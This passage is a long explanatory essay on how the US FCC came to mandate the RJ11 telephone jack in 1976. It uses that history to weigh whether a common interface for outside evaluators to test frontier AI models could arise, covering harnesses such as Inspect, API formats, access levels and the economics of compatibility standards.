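# The registered telephone jack and the prospect of a common interface for evaluating frontier AI models

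## What is an interface standard, and what would one for AI evaluation connect?

An interface is the agreed boundary where two separately made things connect, and the rules each side must follow there. An interface standard sets out those rules in enough detail that makers who have never met can build parts that fit. The small clip-in plug on a telephone cord is an example. One company makes the telephone, another brings the line into the building, and the telephone plugs into the line at a wall socket. In much of the world, the plug and socket follow a pattern called RJ11, which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote into its rules in 1976.

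A similar boundary lies between AI companies and the people who test their products from outside. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others train large AI models and mostly run them on computers they control. An outside tester, such as a government institute or a non-profit laboratory, writes a program that sends questions or tasks to a company's model over the internet, collects the answers and marks them. Nothing physical has to fit, but the program must send questions in a format the company's computers can process, and that format differs between companies.

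### What an interface fixes, and what it leaves alone

Economists usually call interface standards compatibility standards. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) defines these as design rules that help products work together, and gives the thread on nuts and bolts as an example. For a telephone, the rules specify the plug's shape, including its width, its clip and its six contact positions. They also specify the electrical signals. RJ11 puts the line on the two middle contacts, and the telephone exchange keeps about 48 volts across them while the line is idle. Finally, the rules specify what the signals mean. When current starts to flow round the loop, the exchange treats this as a sign that someone has lifted the handset.

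Any of these can fail while the others hold. Many British telephone cords end in the same clip-in plug, called a modular connector, but some carry the line on contacts 3 and 4, as RJ11 does, and others on contacts 2 and 5. The plug fits either kind of telephone, but the telephone won't work with the wrong cord.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a similar case in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tests many models, put questions to gpt-oss 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, through several companies that host it. The requests included a setting for how much effort the model should spend on reasoning. An intermediary service passed the requests on to one host, Amazon Bedrock, but the setting never arrived, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Answers still came back as usual, so only someone who compared the three levels would have noticed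 the problem.

An interface standard leaves each side free to change what is behind the boundary. A telephone, a modem and an answering machine can all use the same socket, and the telephone company can replace its exchange without customers having to buy new telephones. An AI company could likewise change a model's design or the chips it runs on, and a tester could change the questions, without either asking the other.

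Farrell and Simcoe distinguish two kinds of openness. A system is vertically open if independent firms can supply add-ons for it without the owner's permission, as when customers may attach any maker's modem to a telephone line. It is horizontally open if users of rival systems can use the same add-ons, as when one web page displays in every browser. An interface for testing AI would need some of both, so that outsiders could connect their tests to one company's model and use the same tests on its competitors' models.

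### Mandated, formal and de facto standards

Besen and Saloner (1988), in *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services*, describe three ways a standard can come about. A public authority can impose a mandated standard by law or order. Interested parties can negotiate a formal standard, usually in a recognised standards body. Such bodies can seldom enforce their standards, so a formal standard stays voluntary unless a law refers to it. A de facto standard emerges without anyone deciding on it, when most makers follow one specification because the others do.

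These terms describe why people follow a specification, and different people can follow the same one for different reasons. The telephone jack has been all three kinds of standard. The FCC mandated it in the United States. Manufacturers and telephone companies in other countries adopted it although the FCC had no authority over them. Later, the Telecommunications Industry Association, an American standards body, published the connector's requirements as a formal standard, TIA-1096-A.

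Something similar may be under way with the messages that programs send to AI models. OpenAI designed a request format for its own customers, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, notes in *Open Responses* that many products had already cloned it. Epoch AI found that providers generally accept requests in that format, though some support only part of it. A newer OpenAI format has since become the basis of Open Responses, a public specification meant for models from any company. *Multi-Provider Extensions for Agentic AI Inference APIs* (Chen, Jalil and Cocker, 2026) also builds on the newer format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the bodies behind the internet's technical standards. The draft has no official standing and carried an expiry date of September 2026, so the format is still some way from being a formal standard.

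### Why makers converge, and why they sometimes refuse

De facto standards depend on the network effect, which is the gain in a product's value to each user as more people use compatible products. Suppose ten people own telephones, seven on one network and three on another, and the two networks can't call each other. An eleventh buyer can call seven people by joining the larger network or three by joining the smaller one. If the buyer picks the larger, its seven existing members each gain one more person to call, and the twelfth buyer chooses between eight and three. A small early lead can grow this way even if no one requires buyers to choose that network.

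The jack's own network effect is indirect. As more homes have the socket, more firms find it worthwhile to make answering machines and modems that plug into it, which makes the socket more useful. Tests and AI models could be related in the same way. If more developers supported one format, each new test written for that format would work with more models.

Firms that all want a standard may still fail to agree on one, because they may want different ones. Farrell and Simcoe model this as a game between two firms that prefer different designs. If they adopt different designs, each earns B. If they adopt the same design, each earns C, and the firm that preferred it earns a bonus, D. As long as C is larger than B, either firm does better to adopt the other's design than to stand alone, but a larger D gives each more reason to hold out for its own.

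A firm may also prefer no standard at all. Besen and Saloner cite IBM, which was unwilling to accept a common specification for the programming language COBOL because a shared language would have exposed it to more competition. AI developers have a further reason to hesitate. A telephone company gains calls when customers attach more devices, but a common testing interface would in large part bring a developer more scrutiny.

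### One question, from the evaluator to the model and back

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses the phrase "cutting-edge capabilities" for this. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The developer is the company or laboratory that trains the model and controls access to it. An evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work.

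Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as a test that gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to its output. The software that does this is called the harness. It sets the tasks, supplies any tools the model may use, runs the model and records the results. Anthropic distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the test, from the agent harness, which lets a model act through tools, but this report uses "harness" for both unless the difference matters. The harness communicates with the model through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests one program may send to another and the replies it gets.

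*Inspect* is a free harness of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute's *Tutorial* for Inspect includes an example with a single question, about the capital of Australia. The test file contains the question, the right answer (Canberra), a hint, and an instruction for the model to reply with only the answer, or with a code word if it needs help.

The evaluator types a command that names the test file and the model. Inspect takes the question from the file and wraps it in a request. Under Open Responses' *Specification*, the request travels over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. It carries a token that identifies the sender, and its body is structured text with labelled fields for the model's name and the question. The developer's server reads the request and runs the model, which produces its answer piece by piece. The server then sends back structured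 text containing the answer and a label that marks it as complete. If the evaluator had sent too many requests in a short time, the server would have returned an error with the standard code 429, which means that the harness should slow down and try again later.

Inspect then checks whether the answer is the code word. If it is, Inspect adds the hint (the city starts with C, and is neither Sydney nor Melbourne) and sends a second request. Otherwise it compares the answer with "Canberra", marks it right or wrong and logs the whole exchange. Harder tests repeat this loop many times. In another example from the tutorial, a model searches an isolated computer for hidden text by including commands in its replies. The harness runs each command there and sends back the output, up to a limit of 30 messages.

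The evaluator handles the question, the hint and the marking, and the developer handles everything that turns a request into an answer. Only the requests and replies pass between them, so in the simplest case an interface for evaluation has to cover fairly little.

To put the same question to another company's model, the evaluator installs that company's software package, supplies a key from that company and changes the model's name in the command. The test file doesn't change. This works without a common interface largely because Inspect has a separate translator for each company's format. Farrell and Simcoe would class these translators as converters, like travel plug adapters. Converters mean that developers don't have to agree on a format, but the people who maintain the harness must keep every translator up to date, and Epoch AI warns that each added layer may introduce bugs.

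### What a common interface would and would not be

In this report, an evaluation interface is a common specification for how evaluators connect to different developers' models. The question is whether one could arise and spread as the telephone jack did, including to countries that never agreed to it by treaty.

Evaluators using such an interface would connect to a model in the same way, but they could still ask different questions, or ask the same ones and get different scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to repair, Epoch AI reports that changing only the agent harness moved the score of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, by up to 11%, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. Guidance on how to test is a separate project. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology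 (NIST), introduces a draft of voluntary practices for choosing tests, running them and reporting results. The International Network's guide covers similar ground. Under that guide, evaluators should always mark answers by the same criteria, but they may adapt the prompt to each model when the aim is to find out the most it can do.

The interface also would not set a pass mark or require developers to allow testing of their models, just as a telephone jack does not determine what callers talk about or require anyone to buy a telephone.

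People who call for a common interface between developers and evaluators may mean any of three things. One is a technical protocol, which specifies the messages themselves. Open Responses is an example, though it is meant for general use of models, and testing is only one of the benefits its makers mention. It fixes the layout of requests, the types of reply and the error codes. Each company still decides whether users see the model's written reasoning in full, as a summary, in encrypted form or not at all, and that choice can matter a good deal to an evaluator.

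Another is an agreed list of access levels, each a named set of permissions and information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access into black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (some of the model's internals) and white-box (full access to the internals). With such a list, a developer and an evaluator can agree on what the evaluator gets before anyone writes code. The list does not make their software compatible, because two developers could promise the same level and deliver it in different forms that don't work with the same tools.

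The third is a set of legal terms: who may test, who pays, and what the evaluator may publish. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes terms of this kind. Outside auditors would commit to releasing their results when a model launches. If a company wanted its own harness used, the auditor would run both that and a standard one and report both numbers. Companies that helped fund an auditor would hold no seats on its board. These terms don't specify the format of a request, and a working software connection wouldn't release an evaluator from a contract that forbids publication.

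RJ11 most closely resembles the first of these. But American telephone customers also faced rules about which devices they could attach to the line, and charges for attaching them. A dispute over those rules led the regulator to address the plug.

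## How did a US regulator come to choose a telephone connector?

For most of the twentieth century, Americans rented their telephones from the telephone company. In most places that company belonged to the Bell System, which consisted of American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) and its local subsidiaries. The company banned devices it hadn't supplied, and customers who attached one could lose their service. Tran's *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* traces the ban to customers' contracts of 1899 and, from 1913, to the company's tariffs, which are the published lists of charges and conditions that a telephone company files with a regulator.

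In *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, the appeals judge Oakes (1983) explains why regulators accepted the ban for decades. A telephone sends electrical signals into a shared network, and regulators thought the network would work safely only if one company controlled what went into it. The FCC allowed an early exception in 1947 for machines that recorded calls, but it made AT&T responsible for the device that connected them to the line. AT&T returned to the idea of a connecting device twenty years later.

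### A cup and a radio

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped on to a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921. AT&T told shops and users that its tariffs forbade the cup, and some distributors stopped selling it. Tran shows that the Hush-A-Phone Corporation started the case, with a complaint to the FCC in December 1948, though popular accounts often say that AT&T sued. The FCC took seven years to reject the complaint. It found that the cup did no physical harm to the telephone companies' equipment. But when pressed to the face for privacy, the cup made the speaker's voice up to 13 decibels fainter at the other end, and the FCC counted this as a harm to the public.

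A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1956. The telephone companies accepted that callers could get the same privacy by speaking quietly into a cupped hand. In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America*, Bazelon (1956) saw no reason to forbid a device that did the same and left the hand free, since the muffling affected only the two people on the call. He wrote that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". From then on, the test was whether a device harmed anyone else. The FCC told AT&T to permit the Hush-a-Phone and any other harmless device, but AT&T rewrote its tariff as narrowly as it could and still forbade customers to connect their own equipment electrically.

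Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, made a device called the Carterfone that let a person with a mobile radio talk to someone on an ordinary telephone. An operator at the radio's base station laid a telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle, and a circuit switched the radio transmitter on whenever the telephone caller spoke. AT&T forbade the device under the tariff's new wording, even though no wire connected it to the telephone line. Carter sued under the antitrust laws, and the court sent the question of the tariff to the FCC.

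AT&T argued that a company responsible for the whole system had to control every part of it. It said outside equipment would divide the responsibility when something failed, and outside makers would resist any network improvement that made their products obsolete. Johnson (1968), writing for the Commission in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, answered that AT&T had not shown why harmless devices interfered with its responsibilities. AT&T could still improve the network and publish revised standards, and owners would then have to rebuild their devices or stop using them.

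The FCC's hearing examiner had found the Carterfone harmless but thought a general ban on outside devices might still be wise. The commissioners struck out the entire ban and did not replace it. The telephone companies could propose new tariffs "if they so desire" and specify technical standards "if they wish".

### The connecting arrangement

AT&T had appointed a committee in 1967 to prepare for such a ruling. Temin's *Did regulation keep pace with technology?* describes engineers who were wary of outsiders and had worked out in some detail what might go wrong. A badly made device might fail to alert the exchange that a call was starting, cause the exchange to bill a neighbour on a shared line, or cut off a call by sending a 2,600-hertz tone.

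The committee believed technical standards for outside equipment were feasible. But if AT&T approved or rejected its competitors' products, it would risk antitrust suits, and even a good device could do damage if someone installed it badly. A protective box seemed to avoid both problems because it would block harmful signals from any device connected through it, so AT&T wouldn't have to inspect anyone's equipment.

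Under tariffs that took effect on 1 January 1969, customers could wire up their own answering machines or office switchboards, but only through this box, called a connecting arrangement, which the telephone company supplied, installed and maintained. Equipment that worked through the handset, as Carter's did, did not need one. The tariffs also limited the signal power reaching the exchange to about 0.06 milliwatts, averaged over any three seconds, and barred devices from sending energy solely in a band around 2,600 hertz.

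Another condition mattered more to the ordinary household. Only the company's equipment could send control signals such as dialling, which an ordinary telephone does, so customers still couldn't use their own telephones. The FCC's *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968) let the conditions take effect without approving them. According to the majority, the Carterfone ruling covered devices that customers added to the telephone system, and the telephone itself was part of the system. Johnson dissented, comparing AT&T to an electricity company that insisted on making, installing and repairing every toaster that plugged into its sockets. The same could happen with AI if a law required developers to admit evaluators but let each developer design, and charge for, the software that evaluators had to connect through.

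*Phonetele, Inc. v. Public Utilities Com* (Mosk, 1974) records that users of the Phonemaster 1040, a device that stopped a telephone from calling certain area codes, faced a charge of $24 to install a connecting arrangement and $1.80 a month after that, or $132 over five years. California's commission later ordered the telephone companies to supply the arrangement free, and the state's supreme court threw out the finding that the Phonemaster needed one, because the commission had found only that problems "could" arise. Litton, which sold office telephone systems, claimed in its antitrust suit against AT&T that a connecting arrangement cost more than renting a telephone from AT&T. AT&T maintained that its charges only covered its costs, and it charged at all because it didn't want ordinary subscribers to pay for other people's experiments. Temin thinks AT&T's opponents might have attacked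 connecting arrangements less fiercely if the company had given them away.

Different devices needed different boxes. By 1974 there were nearly a hundred kinds, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. The Bell System's *Interconnection Service Manual Volume 2* (1977) lists separate units for answering machines, conferencing devices and headsets. Customers sometimes had to wait for AT&T to develop the right box. In 1968 AT&T promised that by mid-1969 it would have equipment to let computers make and answer calls unattended, but the automatic box for modems, the devices that send computer data over telephone lines, arrived only in mid-1970.

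By January 1972, customers were using more than 10,000 of the boxes made for modems. The total for all kinds of boxes in July 1978 is uncertain. History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II* gives 160,000, but the same site's other chapter gives "1, 160,000". Both cite the same page of an AT&T court filing, so one must be a misprint.

### Did customers' equipment harm the network?

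AT&T had a serious case. A National Academy of Sciences study for the FCC found that outside equipment could harm the network in several ways, and that the connecting arrangement was a suitable protection. The Academy thought a system of certified equipment could also work, but only with proper enforcement, which it said should be the job of a public agency. In 1973 AT&T's chairman, John deButts, publicly opposed certification, calling the network "too valuable a resource to risk" on divided responsibility.

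At least one product bore out the engineers' worries. Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries, and AT&T insisted on a connecting arrangement. The FCC assumed that four batteries could do no harm, but History of Computer Communications recounts that Phonemate had designed the machine badly and that it could cause harm in the wrong circumstances. The two companies agreed that AT&T would supply protective circuitry and Phonemate would put it inside every machine. The settlement showed that a manufacturer could build the protection into its own product.

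The state regulators' national association and seventeen state commissions tried to measure the harm by collecting 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment, using data from AT&T. In April 1973 they announced that such equipment had clearly made telephone service worse. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the same data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. A count of failures shows little by itself, because the companies' telephones also broke down. But most of the customers' equipment wired to the network sat behind connecting arrangements, as the law required, so the FCC's comparison couldn't show what would happen without them.

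Better evidence on that point came from equipment that had never had a box. Small independent telephone companies, military bases and television networks had all sent signals directly into the Bell network for years, apparently without trouble. These were special cases under some control, as Temin concedes, but there were many of them. The FCC relied on such experience in 1975, when it found that users who had long connected without a box had caused no demonstrated harm. Litton's lawyers gave the example of two Atlanta hotels that used the same brand of switchboard. One hotel leased its switchboard from AT&T, which had bought it from the maker and required no box. The other hotel had bought its switchboard directly from the maker and had to have a box.

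Litton also obtained AT&T's internal papers. In 1968 a task force had described the connecting arrangement as "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier" to customers who wanted their own equipment. According to a 1971 report, the telephone companies found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm". The jury decided that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith and awarded Litton about $92 million, which the law trebled. Oakes upheld the award on appeal, though the rules of appeal required him to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton. AT&T noted that several state regulators had also supported the connecting arrangement. Temin judges the company less harshly and sees the 1969 tariffs as its first real opening to competition. But even if all the engineers' fears were sound, they justified only limits on what went into the network, which AT&T could have imposed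 without owning the connecting device.

### Registration instead of the box

The FCC opened a proceeding in June 1972, Docket 19528, to decide whether customers could do without AT&T's boxes. It referred the question to a joint board of three federal and four state commissioners. Under the rules the FCC announced late in 1975, a manufacturer could register a model of telephone or answering machine with the FCC by showing that it met published technical limits. Customers could then connect any unit of that model directly to the line. The procedures and specifications ran to 112 pages.

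Manufacturers didn't have to register their equipment, since customers could still attach unregistered equipment through a connecting arrangement. The FCC also required the telephone companies to register the models they supplied, reasoning that if the rules bound only one competitor, the other could exploit them. But it exempted almost everything the companies already had in use. The FCC excluded office switchboards at first. In 1976 it admitted those with built-in protective circuits, and in 1978 it stopped requiring the circuits.

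Registration kept the limit on harmful signals that AT&T's engineers had wanted, but put it in a public specification that any maker could meet. A public agency ran the scheme, as the National Academy had advised.

### The states and the telephone companies go to court

State regulators set local rates, and they kept home service cheap by letting the telephone companies charge more than cost for switchboards, business telephones and extension telephones. If customers bought that equipment elsewhere, the subsidy would shrink. The regulators' association estimated that this would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. The Bell System estimated that complying with registration would cost it $350 million, a figure the FCC called unsupported. After the FCC simplified the scheme, Bell cut its estimate to $94 million for the first year.

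Several states had already tried to stop customers from connecting their own equipment. North Carolina's utilities commission planned to allow such equipment on local exchanges only if customers used it solely for interstate calls. Hardly anyone could have complied, because about 97 per cent of calls stayed within a state and people used the same telephone for in-state and interstate calls. In 1974 the FCC ruled that states could not override its policy in this way, and North Carolina appealed.

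The Communications Act of 1934 gives the FCC authority over interstate communication and leaves communication within a state to that state. Because people use the same telephone for both, a state ban on a device and federal permission to use it couldn't both take effect. In 1976 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled two to one that the federal rule must prevail, because Congress had told the FCC to secure an efficient nationwide service.

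A year later, the same court, the Fourth Circuit, reviewed the registration programme itself in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The states argued that telephones belonged under state control because people used them mostly for local calls. The court found it hard to believe that Congress had made the FCC's powers depend on subscribers' calling habits. The telephone companies objected that the FCC was regulating independent manufacturers, over whom it had no authority. The court replied that registration was voluntary for manufacturers. It added that, until then, the telephone companies' tariffs had given the companies "private lawmaking authority" over those manufacturers.

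The challengers also complained that the FCC had never studied what registration would do to telephone rates. The court replied that customers had been free to buy their own equipment since 1969, so registration would only remove the boxes, and AT&T itself had always maintained that it made no profit on those. Judge Widener, dissenting, argued that the boxes were the reason so few people had bought their own telephones. A customer who did had to rent a box that the company's telephone didn't need. Widener had the better economic argument, since the programme was hardly worth years of litigation if it would change so little. The majority's narrower point was that the law didn't oblige the FCC to finish a full economic study before it acted.

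Widener was the only one of the court's own judges on the case, and two visiting judges outvoted him. All the others had disqualified themselves because they owned AT&T stock, according to History of Computer Communications. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case, the second time in October 1977. The telephone companies tried once more, proposing that every household line keep at least one company-owned telephone, but the FCC rejected the proposal in August 1978.

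### Why direct connection needed a plug

While the telephone company installed every connecting arrangement, customers didn't need a standard plug because the company's installer joined the wires. But they depended on that installer, and Litton presented evidence that AT&T took advantage of this by changing installation dates, failing to deliver the boxes, and sometimes cutting the existing wires flush with the office wall before Litton's equipment went in. Registration would have been worth much less to customers if they had still had to wait for an AT&T installer to connect the equipment they had bought.

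More than two thousand telephone companies made up the national network, and a manufacturer that wanted to sell one model nationwide needed it to fit every company's wall sockets. The FCC therefore required registered equipment, except for switchboards and multi-line office telephones, to connect through standard plugs and jacks.

Widener also objected to this rule, in which he saw no safety purpose. He wrote, correctly, that the plug was meant to make it easy for subscribers to replace the company's equipment with someone else's. He added that the FCC had made no finding that such competition would benefit the public. For the design, the FCC turned to a small clip-in connector that the Bell System had developed for its own telephones.

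## What did the 1976 order fix, and what did it leave open?

The FCC didn't want to pick a connector at first, so its 1975 decision on registration left the telephone companies and equipment makers to agree on designs for the standard plugs and jacks. Confused companies responded with a series of inquiries. In January 1976 the FCC called meetings at its Washington offices and invited about 2,000 firms, using the mailing list AT&T used to send technical data to manufacturers. Attendees recommended three connectors that the Bell System already used: small clip-in ones with six and eight contact positions, and a larger one with fifty.

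The FCC published the proposals for comment in April 1976, adopted them with a few changes on 29 June, and put them into force on 12 July. The drawings, wiring diagrams and RJ11 code were all in the rules by then, although people often say the jacks were added only in 1980.

### Why the FCC took Bell's design

The 1975 decision had ruled out any plug that makers could produce only under licence from a telephone company. That excluded Bell's small connectors, because Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, licensed the patents on them.

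The FCC relaxed its own rule for several reasons. The connectors were light, sturdy and cheap to make, and nobody had offered anything cheaper or more versatile. The Bell companies had already installed more than 15 million of the small jacks, without any order from the FCC and at no extra charge to customers, and expected to reach 30 million by the end of 1976. The FCC heard at the meetings that the new plugs were reducing the cost of telephone service. A different design would have required an adapter in every household with one of Bell's new jacks.

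The commenters argued about royalties, and none opposed the designs. Exxon Enterprises, an offshoot of the oil company, wanted the FCC to keep its ban on licensing. AT&T took this as a complaint that AT&T would get a "windfall", and replied that free use of the designs would give the windfall to its competitors. AT&T had a point, since it had developed the connector, but the FCC was about to make nearly every competitor use it.

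The FCC worried more about discrimination than about the size of the licence fees. A telephone company could keep a rival's equipment off the network by refusing the rival a licence or charging it more than others. AT&T was about to lose its control over the connecting box, and a patent on the plug might have restored that control. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, the firm whose design prevails wins a bonus. AT&T still won that bonus, but the FCC limited its size.

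### The patent licences

The FCC let Western Electric keep charging for its patents on four conditions:

- Western Electric had to use the same two printed forms for all its licences on the plugs and jacks.
- It had to charge everyone the same standard royalties. Under the simpler form these could not exceed 5 per cent of the price of a plug or jack, with a much lower ceiling for cords.
- AT&T and its subsidiaries had to give away enough product information for a competent manufacturer to make the parts.
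- On request, AT&T had to add licences on its matching foreign patents at no further charge.

AT&T expected the royalty to be between half a cent and one cent apiece. At the full 5 per cent, that implies a price of 10 to 20 cents for a plug or jack. The FCC warned that it would reconsider if the royalties were out of proportion to this estimate. Western Electric might be the only source in the first months, so the FCC also held AT&T to a promise that, until other makers were producing the parts, Western Electric would sell them to anyone at the price it charged the Bell companies.

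The FCC printed both forms in full. In the one-way form, Western Electric lets a manufacturer use its patents in return for royalties. In the mutual form, the manufacturer still pays royalties, but it also lets Western Electric and AT&T use the manufacturer's patents free of charge for the kinds of product the two sides list. Only a company with patents of its own, such as IBM, had anything to offer under the mutual form. The 5 per cent ceiling applied to the one-way form, and both forms left the actual rates blank.

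Either licence let a manufacturer make the parts or have someone else make them, and it lasted as long as the patents did. It also covered inventions that Bell's engineers made in the five years after signing, so Western Electric couldn't patent an improvement a year later and shut existing licensees out of it.

Sales abroad needed separate terms, because a patent applies only in the country that grants it. If AT&T also held a French patent, it could have sued an American licensee that shipped plugs to France, or the licensee's customers there. The forms prevented this by granting anything made under the American licence a royalty-free immunity under AT&T's foreign patents. The manufacturer still owed the American royalty on plugs it sold abroad.

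The immunity didn't cover plugs made in other countries. IBM raised this in its comments and asked for worldwide rights under AT&T's patents, which the fourth condition provided. A firm could therefore get permission to make and sell the connector abroad before any foreign regulator had shown an interest in it.

The terms still favoured AT&T in some ways. Twice a year, each licensee had to send its competitor Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, a certified statement of which parts it had sold and at what price. Western Electric could also audit the licensee's books once a year. A licensee that objected to Western Electric's auditors could ask for an outside accounting firm, but Western Electric would propose the firm. The forms also disclaimed any duty to supply technical information. That made the FCC's third condition important, because a licensee could have permission to make a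 part without knowing how to make it.

### The plug rule and the gauges

The central rule, § 68.104, required nearly all connections to the telephone network to use the standard plugs and jacks, "or equivalent", and to allow easy and immediate disconnection. It also required that pulling out one plug not disturb other equipment on the line.

The plug had a safety purpose, though Judge Widener saw none. The FCC was letting untrained people connect equipment to a shared network, and it wanted them to be able to undo any mistake. If a new answering machine tied up the line, its owner could unplug it and the telephone would work again.

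The telephone companies asked for a long list of exemptions, including lifts, hospitals, prisons, hotel rooms and restaurants. These would have applied only to equipment that the companies supplied. The FCC exempted hazardous locations, for customers' equipment as well as the companies', and refused the rest. Several requests concerned theft, but the FCC pointed out that a loop round the cord, too small for the plug to pass through, would deter a thief just as well as permanent wiring did.

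A second rule, § 68.500, set the dimensions. The FCC's *Sec. 68.500 Specifications*, in its 1997 version, shows how a manufacturer checks a six-position jack with three gauges, which are blocks of exact size. The "go" gauge, 9.75 millimetres wide and 6.71 high, must fit into the jack and come out with a pull of no more than two pounds. The other two are "no-go" gauges, which must either not fit or stick if they do. One is slightly too wide, at 10.01 millimetres, but low enough to enter easily, so it detects only excess width. The other is narrow but slightly too high, at 6.96 millimetres. If a jack passes all three tests, the width and height of its opening are each within a range of about a quarter of a millimetre. Two manufacturers can therefore check their jacks without seeing each other's products.

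Where the plug and jack touch, the specification requires hard gold at least 0.00127 millimetres thick on each side, or a material that performs as well. The contacts must press together with a force of at least 100 grams.

The FCC described these designs as generic types and expected manufacturers to improve on them, but any new design had to fit the existing plugs and jacks. Makers had a good deal of freedom beyond the contact surfaces and the opening. Wall plates, dust covers and outdoor boxes could take any form that accepted a standard plug on a cord. Plugs could also be cordless, like the one on the back of many wall telephones, which slides into the jack when the telephone is mounted. The words "or equivalent" didn't override patent law, so a maker could avoid Western Electric's royalty only with a design that fitted Bell's parts without using Bell's inventions.

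### Connecting one telephone

A third rule, § 68.502, specifies the wiring and gives each pattern a code for customers to use when ordering a jack. If a customer with a registered telephone orders a jack without naming a code, the telephone company must install RJ11 (in full, RJ11C, or RJ11W for a wall-mounted telephone). The installer connects the line's two wires, called ring and tip, to contacts 3 and 4 in the middle of the jack. The FCC reserved positions 1, 2, 5 and 6 for the telephone company's use.

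The family can do the rest by pushing the plug in until its plastic tab clicks into place. Metal blades in the plug press against spring wires in the jack, connecting the telephone across the line in parallel with any others in the house. When a call comes in, all the telephones ring, and lifting any handset answers it.

A family that wanted an answering machine beside the telephone needed a second socket there. At the meetings, AT&T had accepted that telephone companies would supply a double adapter for this. In its last round of comments, AT&T asked the FCC to drop the requirement, but the FCC kept it. The companies also had to supply adapters for three older kinds of socket, and customers could buy their own instead.

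Many homes had no telephone socket. Their wires were screwed to a small connecting block, and converting the block meant paying for a visit from the telephone company. Phonemate, the answering-machine maker, and the New York Public Interest Research Group proposed a replacement cover that would turn the block into a standard jack and that householders could fit themselves. The FCC had heard that Canada's registration scheme already treated this cover as standard.

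AT&T predicted that customers would meddle with the wires. The FCC called this unsubstantiated speculation but still rejected the cover, with some reluctance, because someone who damaged the wiring couldn't repair it by pulling out a plug. GTE, which ran many telephone companies outside the Bell System, also said the cover would break some of its blocks. Households with old blocks therefore still needed a visit from the company's installer before they could connect their own telephones. The FCC expected the problem to shrink as the companies replaced old blocks during repairs.

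### Jacks for other equipment

RJ11 was the simplest of several dozen patterns. RJ14 uses the same six-position connector and adds a second line on contacts 2 and 5, so a one-line telephone plugged into an RJ14 socket still works and connects to the first line. RJ15 used a weatherproof connector and was for boats in marinas.

Burglar alarms needed a different jack. An alarm that dials for help must first cut off every telephone in the house, or a burglar could block the call by lifting a handset. It therefore has to sit between the incoming line and all the telephones. Its jack has eight positions and contains springs that keep the line connected while nothing is plugged in. Rollins Protective Services, an alarm company, asked the FCC to make this the standard jack for everyone, since it could do nearly everything RJ11 could. The FCC agreed that it could, but refused because most customers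 would have paid for a more expensive part they didn't need.

Modems were harder, because telephone lines weaken signals by different amounts. The FCC wanted a modem's signal to be no stronger than 12 decibels below one milliwatt (about 0.06 milliwatts) when it reached the exchange, the same limit as in AT&T's 1969 tariffs. A modem with a signal strong enough for a long line would exceed that limit on a short one.

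The meetings produced a solution in which the installer measured the line's loss and put a matching resistor in the jack, and the modem set its output by the resistor's value. If the line lost 5 decibels, the resistor was 2,520 ohms and the modem transmitted at 7 decibels below a milliwatt. If the line lost only 2 decibels, the resistor was 9,200 ohms and the modem transmitted at 10 below. In both cases the signal arrived at 12 below. One model of modem could therefore work on lines of very different lengths, while the telephone company kept control of the signal level. Makers who wanted something simpler could fix a modem's output at 9 decibels below a milliwatt or less and use any standard jack.

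An interface for AI evaluation could handle some differences between developers in the same way. Each developer could use a standard field to state its limits, such as how many requests an evaluator may send per minute, and a harness could adjust to them.

The 1976 order left office telephone systems unsettled. Older systems had a simple boundary between the central unit and the desk telephones, where a standard jack could go. Newer systems integrated the two so closely that the FCC thought there might no longer be a clearly definable interface between them. It left the question of which makers' telephones should work with which makers' central units to another proceeding.

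### Limits on harm, not on quality

A registered telephone could still be a bad telephone. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) lists the four harms that the rules were meant to prevent:

- electrical hazards to telephone company staff
- damage to the company's equipment
- faults in its billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the equipment's user and the person at the other end of the call.

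The exception in the last item matters most, and it follows the appeals court's ruling on the Hush-A-Phone. A telephone that made both speakers hard to hear could pass, so long as it didn't disturb anyone else's calls. The FCC left quality to consumer protection law and the market, but it made rules about hearing aids and volume control so that people with disabilities could use the telephone.

This narrow aim helped new manufacturers. AT&T could no longer keep a competitor's answering machine off the network because its engineers thought the machine was poorly designed, even if they were right. But buyers could mistake registration for a mark of quality, when it meant only that the device was unlikely to harm anyone else's service.

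The rules included many pages of equipment requirements, but the FCC pointed out that the basic obligation fell on the telephone companies, which had to let customers connect any equipment that complied. A comparable rule for AI evaluation would let a developer refuse tests that endangered its systems or slowed service for its other customers, but not tests it thought were badly designed.

### From 130 pages to a few principles

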